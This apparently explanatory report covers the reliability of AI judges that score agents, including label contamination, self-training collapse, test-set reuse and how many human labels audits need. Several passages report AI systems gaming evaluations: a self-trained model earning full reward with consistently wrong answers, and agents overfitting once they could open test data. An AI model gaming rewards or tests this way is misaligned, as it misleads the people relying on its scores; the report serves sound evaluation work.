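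The effect also appeared in real company data, where GPT-4.1 rechecked an older classifier's labels for messaging campaigns. It corrected 21.6% of 222 wrong labels when it couldn't see them, but only 11.3% when it could. At those rates, a new judge would correct about 27 of the 125 errors in the example without seeing the old verdicts, and about 14 after seeing them. In another test, GPT-4.1 saw deliberately wrong labels for 219 messages. It had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label for 17 of those 167.

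Telling the judge to disregard earlier results prevented the loss of accuracy on those 219 messages, but it didn't reduce the drop in scores on the one text where the researchers tried it. Leaving the old verdict out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

If the team instead trains a new judge on the old verdicts, the new judge can learn the old one's errors. If it copied the judge in the example perfectly, it would wrongly pass the same 100 trials. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) that labels new data and then trains on its own labels. The paper identifies errors carrying over from one round to the next as a main challenge.

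Repeatedly training a model on its own verdicts can make it much less accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a model that answered each question several times and treated its most common answer as correct. A model trained this way can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Within about 260 training steps, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48, while the reward kept rising. In another experiment, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

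*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's initial biases. The proof assumes that a model learns from examples in its prompt roughly as Bayesian statistics prescribes, which may not be true of every model.

But self-training doesn't always fail. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama to compare answers to questions about images. For open-ended questions, the model wrote an answer and then a damaged version of it, for instance with the wrong number of objects. For questions with short answers, it paired its most common answer with a different one. The judge then compared each pair in both orders. They trained it only on the comparisons where it preferred the expected answer both times, and repeated the process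 four times.

The judge's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 0.38 to 0.54 in the detailed results (the abstract gives 0.51). A likely reason is that many of the training labels came from how the pairs were made instead of from the judge's opinion. The gain was smaller on a second benchmark, from 0.50 to 0.54, and accuracy on its safety questions was still only 0.33. AI models supplied some of the first benchmark's labels, whereas the second relied on correct answers and human experts. The researchers also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training, so these scores aren't fully independent evidence.

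According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which training without outside labels works are unsettled. Even the methods that work often depend on people. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that many self-trained judges still start from human examples, use prompts written by people, or follow a judging format that people designed.

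In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-made labels as the main cause of collapse and finds that it matters which ones people correct. A team training a judge may therefore do well to label the most troublesome trials. To measure the judge afterwards, the team needs a separate random sample, because the troublesome trials make the judge look worse than it is.

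### Reusing a test set after seeing its scores

A team can spoil a test set even if people wrote every label without AI help. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst chose attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set because the analyst had chosen its attributes partly for their chance correlations with the test labels.

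The paper's remedy, Thresholdout, checks ideas against the test set without giving the analyst direct access to it. If an idea scores about the same on the training and test sets, the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, Thresholdout returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Thresholdout stops returning results once the budget runs out.

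Limiting feedback works because it limits what the developer can adapt to. Suppose the test set has a one-in-a-million chance of badly misjudging any given agent chosen in advance. After ten yes-or-no answers, a developer could have ended up with no more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different agents. The chance that the test set badly misjudges the final agent is therefore at most about one in a thousand. Ten exact scores could carry far more information, so this guarantee would be much weaker.

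Software that improves itself can make hundreds of such decisions. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest land, up to eight per round for 200 rounds. With one common selection method, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The researchers attribute this to picking the luckiest of several candidates, testing many times, and designing later candidates around earlier results on the same data.

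The REUSE method tells the model only which change was accepted, and it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. Suppose a new version wins on 60 of the 100 test cases where its result differs from the old version's. Chance alone would produce at least 60 wins 2.8% of the time, so the new version would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. With eight candidates per round and a 5% limit on errors over the whole search, REUSE allows each first-round candidate an error rate of at most 0.16%, so it would reject the new version.

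REUSE accepted no false improvements in 60 runs, but neither did a simpler strict test, so the limited feedback alone may not explain the result. Accepting false improvements also did little harm. With 2,000 test examples, simply accepting the best-scoring change improved the program by 7.04 points, which the test set overstated by only 0.43 points. REUSE improved it by 7.02 points.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little harm from ordinary reuse. They had Claude agents develop machine learning models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw the scores. Fresh agents could also largely reproduce the best models from a 32-token description, which is too short to contain many quirks of the test data. Agents overfitted seriously when they could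 open the test data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their results on that data were more than 10% better than on data they hadn't seen.

These experiments had thousands of test examples, while evaluators of agents may have only a few hundred human labels. For one-bit feedback with 5,000 examples and 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues derive a guaranteed margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. With 200 examples, the same formula gives about 12 and 24 points. These are worst-case figures, but they show how weak the guarantee becomes when a small test set is used repeatedly.

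Wahi applied the idea to tuning agents. The software splits the cases once, shows the optimiser only the training part, and releases only the overall pass rate on the held-out part. Most of these held-out sets contained four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Wahi therefore skips the held-out set when there are fewer than 20 cases.

Limiting feedback protects against fitting a particular sample of trials, but it can't correct the labels. If the judge in the example had labelled the test set, a team could follow all these precautions and still report a pass rate of 57.5%.

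### Keeping the routes closed

Every label needs a record of who or what proposed it, whether a person saw a judge's verdict before deciding, and which models helped. An evaluator testing a judge can then leave out all labels that came from that judge or a related model. Evaluators should also keep dropped trials and tasks on file, with the reason and any score that influenced the decision, so that someone can restore them. The judge's verdicts are still useful when recorded as verdicts rather than labels, for example in PPI++, which combines model predictions with human labels.

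Before running any judge, the team should also set aside a random portion of the trials for people to label without AI help. The team should not use these trials to drop tasks, revise a prompt, or choose or train a judge. If it set aside 200 of the 1,000 trials, the judge would agree with people on about 175 of them, or 87.5%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to show that the figures of 97.5% and 100% are wrong. If the team later uses this portion to choose between judges, it needs a new one to measure the judge it chooses.

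People can still spend most of their time on suspicious trials, as long as every trial has a known chance of selection above zero. For example, the team could label all 425 trials that the judge failed and a random tenth of the 575 that it passed. About 10 of the passes in that sample would be false. Each stands for 10 trials, so the team would estimate that the judge had wrongly passed about 100, give or take about 50. If the team labelled none of the passes, it could not estimate how many were false, however it weighted the other labels.

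## Repeating the human check and reporting the result

Independent human labels show how accurate a judge was on the agents, tasks and rubric they covered. Dietz argues that the result is valid only in that setting and that using it elsewhere is extrapolation. Agents and judges change every few months, so an evaluator has to know when an old check no longer applies and how many labels a new one needs.

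### Events that call for new labels

| Event | Why the old error rates may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New agent family | It may fail in different ways, or be related to the judge | Label a random sample of the new agent's trials |
| New judge model, version or prompt | It may make different mistakes | Run it on the labelled trials already on file |
| Changed rubric | The old labels answer a different question | Relabel the trials that the new wording affects |
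| Scores bunching near the top | The judge may be missing the remaining failures | Label trials from the top agents, mostly ones the judge passed |
| An agent known to use a judge | It has already discarded work that a similar judge would fail | Label the work it finally submits |

Changing the judge's model can affect how well it performs, even if the prompt stays the same. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) tested the UMBRELA search judge on models other than the original GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 did about as well, Llama 3.3 70B slightly worse, and smaller models worse still. A team that switches to a cheaper model therefore can't rely on the old validation.

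Judges also differ in strictness. Apollo Research (2026) inserted failures into coding agents' transcripts and had models score 2,904 transcripts for severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus. If a company alerts its staff whenever a score passes a fixed threshold, switching between these judges would change the number of alerts even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

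Fiedler points out that a new judge doesn't always require new labels, because the evaluator can run it on the existing calibration set. This works only if the labelled trials still resemble current ones and nobody used them to choose the new judge. A provider may update a hosted judge model without telling anyone. Rerunning the judge on the same stored trials every week would reveal such an update, but not a change in the agents.

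Scores that are close together are harder to interpret. Four agents that all score about 97% may be equally good, or the judge may no longer be able to tell them apart, and only human labels can settle which. Agents with a judge inside them deserve particular suspicion, since *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found a similar problem in search. In TREC data from 2019 and 2020, AI judges significantly favoured search systems that ranked documents with a language model.

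After any of these events, the evaluator should treat new scores as provisional until the check is complete. If the error rates have changed, the evaluator recalculates every corrected score since the change. If nobody knows when the change happened, every score since the last successful check is in doubt.

### How many trials to label

Suppose a company requires its judge to have a specificity of at least 0.90 and wants to notice if it falls to 0.80. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power). The standard formula gives the number of human-failed trials it needs:

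n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to 80% power. If people mark 30% of trials as failures, the company has to label about 290 randomly chosen trials (86 / 0.3) to find 86 failures. A sample of 290 could easily contain fewer than 86, and labeling about 335 trials would reduce that risk to 5%.

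A judge with a specificity of 0.90 would miss about 9 of the 86 failures. If the judge misses 15 or more, the company should conclude that it has become worse. A judge whose specificity has fallen to 0.80 would miss about 17. An exact calculation shows that the threshold of 15 would detect that drop 76% of the time, slightly less often than the approximate formula estimates.

Other questions take many more labels.

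| What the company wants to detect | Human-failed trials | Random trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from a required 0.90 to 0.80 | 86 | 290 |
| The same, if people fail only 10% of trials | 86 | 860 |
| Fall from a required 0.90 to 0.85 | 316 | 1,050 |
| Fall from 0.90 to 0.80 between two samples | 199 in each | 660 in each |

The last row applies when the figure of 0.90 was estimated from an earlier sample. The second row shows that the check takes more work as agents improve, because failures become harder to find.

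The trials should come from the agents in use now, with a separate sample for each agent whose score matters. Every trial still needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, including trials where the judges agree and no customer complains.

Trials don't all need the same chance of being chosen for human labelling. Since specificity depends on how many failures the judge wrongly passed, labels are often most useful on trials it passed. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a 30% failure rate among trials, labelling 290 random trials gives a margin of error of about ±6.3 points on specificity. Labelling 240 trials that the judge passed and 50 that it failed, and weighting them correctly, reduces the margin to ±5.4 points.

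These figures also assume independent trials, so 290 different tasks are better than 29 tasks with ten trials each. If two people spend ten minutes each on every trial, the check takes about 97 person-hours. A company can spread this work over several months, but it should decide in advance when to run the test, because testing after every batch would produce false alarms more than 5% of the time.

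### Dietz's four conditions

Dietz draws mostly on research into search to set out four conditions under which a judge can give reliable scores. The evaluator can design for three of them, but the fourth, independence, also depends on how other people build their agents.

The judge and the agent shouldn't share a model family, prompts or training signals. This requirement may rule out the most accurate judge available, and it is hard to verify for commercial agents.

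The evaluator can split the question of whether the airline's agent did well into narrower questions, such as whether it checked the cancellation rules and whether it refused a forbidden request. People can inspect these questions and see which one the judge got wrong. But somebody has to write them for each kind of task, and failures that no question covers don't affect the score.

The test needs evidence that a model can't guess. If the judge can work out the expected answer from the request alone, the test only checks whether two language models agree. Dietz's safeguard is material written by people, such as a list of required facts. Writing it takes expert time, and Dietz concedes that people find it increasingly difficult to write material that models can't predict. Such evidence is easier to get when testing agents. For example, nobody can guess from a customer's request whether the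 reservation still exists after the agent has finished. The evaluator has to save that end state and show it to the judge.

In a continuing human audit, people label work from current systems in every development cycle, so the cost recurs. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) says a large TREC campaign easily costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Some researchers reject the need for repeated audits. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge for reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. Its developers compared the judge with human assessors and offer it for scoring future systems without new human assessments. They say those scores will be consistent with the leaderboard based on human assessments, but a comparison with past systems can't establish that.

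In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) argues that people can't review every agent run because teams test so many combinations of models, prompts and tools. The paper recommends that experts write the traps, scoring guidelines and audit rules once, and that software apply them repeatedly. Bousetouane, who works for a company named after the testing software in the study, used this method on 23,500 agent turns in finance, healthcare and code generation.

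This is a good argument against reviewing every run, but a random audit needs about 290 labels whether the company runs a thousand trials or a million. Bousetouane also separates failures that can be proved from the log, such as an agent claiming to have used a tool it never called, from the judges' subjective scores. Code can keep checking for the provable failures as agents change, provided the log is complete, but the subjective scores need new human labels.

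### Blind tests of judges at TREC

TREC Auto-Judge has AI judges score reports before people assess them. No model can therefore have trained on the human verdicts, though its training data may cover the topics. The reports come from systems that teams submit to TREC in the same year, and the organisers remove the names of teams and systems. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes an earlier competition that compared 42 sets of AI labels from eight teams, but it used a search collection from 2023.

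Developers can submit a judge as a file of scores or as working software on TIRA, a platform for running research competitions. With the software, the organisers can rerun the judge on new reports, on deliberately altered documents or with a newer language model. For the 2026 round, they released the reports on 26 August and accepted judges' scores until 14 October, with the human assessments due after the TREC conference.

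In a pilot on TREC 2025 data, Farzi and colleagues tested two language-model judges and a simple formula combining keyword matching with report length. The table gives Kendall's tau between each method's ranking and the official ranking. DRAGUN is the task about trusting news articles, and the other two tasks ask for answers or reports with citations.

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME (required facts covered) |
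|---|---|---|---|
| Formula without a language model | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.691 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.673 |

On DRAGUN, the formula ordered more pairs of systems correctly than either language model, although the models did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems. On that version, no judge in the table scored above 0.47 on any task. The results show that a judge that works on one task may fail on another. These were older models with basic prompts, so the scores don't measure what the best current judges can do.

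The pilot is also partly circular. RAGTIME's official scores came from AutoARGUE, a judge running on Llama 3.3 70B, and RAGTIME was the only task where Llama 3.1 beat Qwen. The difference is too small to prove that the shared model family caused Llama 3.1's lead, but a high tau on this task partly reflects agreement with another AI judge.

RAGTIME also shows that changing a judge's version can change how it ranks systems. Farzi and colleagues reused AutoARGUE's prompt for checking citations, but with Llama 3.1 and a different way of combining the verdicts. Tau with AutoARGUE's ranking was only 0.465, so the two rankings disagreed on about 27% of pairs of systems. The experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the new way of combining verdicts.

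The track could contribute to the problem it measures. *TREC Auto-Judge*, the proposal for the track by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, plans to name a best judge each year and encourage researchers to use it in the next cycle when they can't get human assessments. Developers would then have a good reason to build that judge into their systems. Dietz says elsewhere that the track shouldn't serve as a one-time certification.

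A company can copy the most useful part of this design without waiting for an equivalent service for agents. It can finalize its judge and prompt before people label the test trials, and withhold the labels from the judge's developers until the judge's verdicts have been submitted.

### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge-based scores covers the statistics. The table below adds the judge's version, the evidence it received, its relation to the agent and the source of the labels. The last column gives the entries for the main judge in Im's tau2-bench study.

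| Item | Why readers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates, and any correction | The judge's pass rate isn't the human pass rate | Share of 2,160 trials handled correctly; raw score 95% |
| Judge, prompt and version | A change to any of them can alter the errors | GPT-4.1 mini, temperature 0.4, two calls, with the prompt published |
| Evidence shown | Missing or shortened evidence can cause wrong verdicts | Customer's scenario and transcript, with long tool results cut; no policy |
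| Relation to the agent | Shared models or training can bias the score | Same model as one of the two agents |
| Calibration design | Error rates from one agent may not fit another | 120 labelled trials, weighted to represent both agents together |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with intervals | They show whether a correction can work | 0.97 and 0.08; corrected pass rate uncertain by about ±90 points |
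| Source of the labels | Seeing AI verdicts can change people's labels | Im and a colleague, working without the judge's verdicts |

The first item should also state whether the score describes only the benchmark's own tasks or a wider population of similar tasks, a distinction the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws in its document AI 800-3. The margin of error is usually larger for the wider population. Fiedler asks evaluators to state which sources of random variation their intervals include, such as the choice of test items, the choice of calibration items and repeated runs of the judge.

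Comparing two agents requires the judge's error rates for each agent separately, and an interval for the difference in Youden's J. If the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimate that looks best. In Fiedler's biology test, an evaluator who chose a method after seeing the results could have declared either model the winner.

Guerra and colleagues also recommend reporting each judge's results separately, since an average can hide opposite reactions to the same context.

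### What evaluators disclose now

Many published scores lack this information. Fiedler says that evaluators commonly report raw judge scores without corrections or intervals, and Guerra and colleagues say that evaluators rarely report how they set up their judges. According to the Auto-Judge proposal, even TREC organisers choose their judges ad hoc, with little evidence that they have chosen the best ones.

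Some leaderboards disclose more. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), from a company that ranks models by task, reports 468 measured offsets for judge bias across 26 judges. Over 54,334 judgements, the answer shown first averaged 7.87 out of 10 and the answer shown last averaged 7.73. Fronset ranks a model on a task only if the 95% interval for its average score is within ±0.2 points, which excludes 74% of its results. This protects readers from rankings based on noise, but it doesn't show that the judges are right.

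Google's October 2026 guidance covers part of the list. Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026) reports that the guidance recommends running a judge several times on the same output, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and using more than one judge. The guidance also warns that judges may overrate models from their own family. As reported, it gives no rule for when to repeat the human comparison.

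Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice, without immediate human review, when an evaluation is getting worse. Disagreement is a useful warning, but continued agreement is only weak evidence that the evaluation still works, because a new agent might fool both judges. The Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But accurate judges also agree with each other, so evaluators need human labels to tell whether the judges are right or making the same mistakes.

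Official guidance for agents is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices, and observed that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with research on how reliably agents perform. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers readers to the NIST draft and several other guides for guidance on agents. In August, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on assessing AI systems' real-world effects. As long as the practices remain voluntary, a customer who wants the information in the reporting list has to ask the agent's vendor for it.
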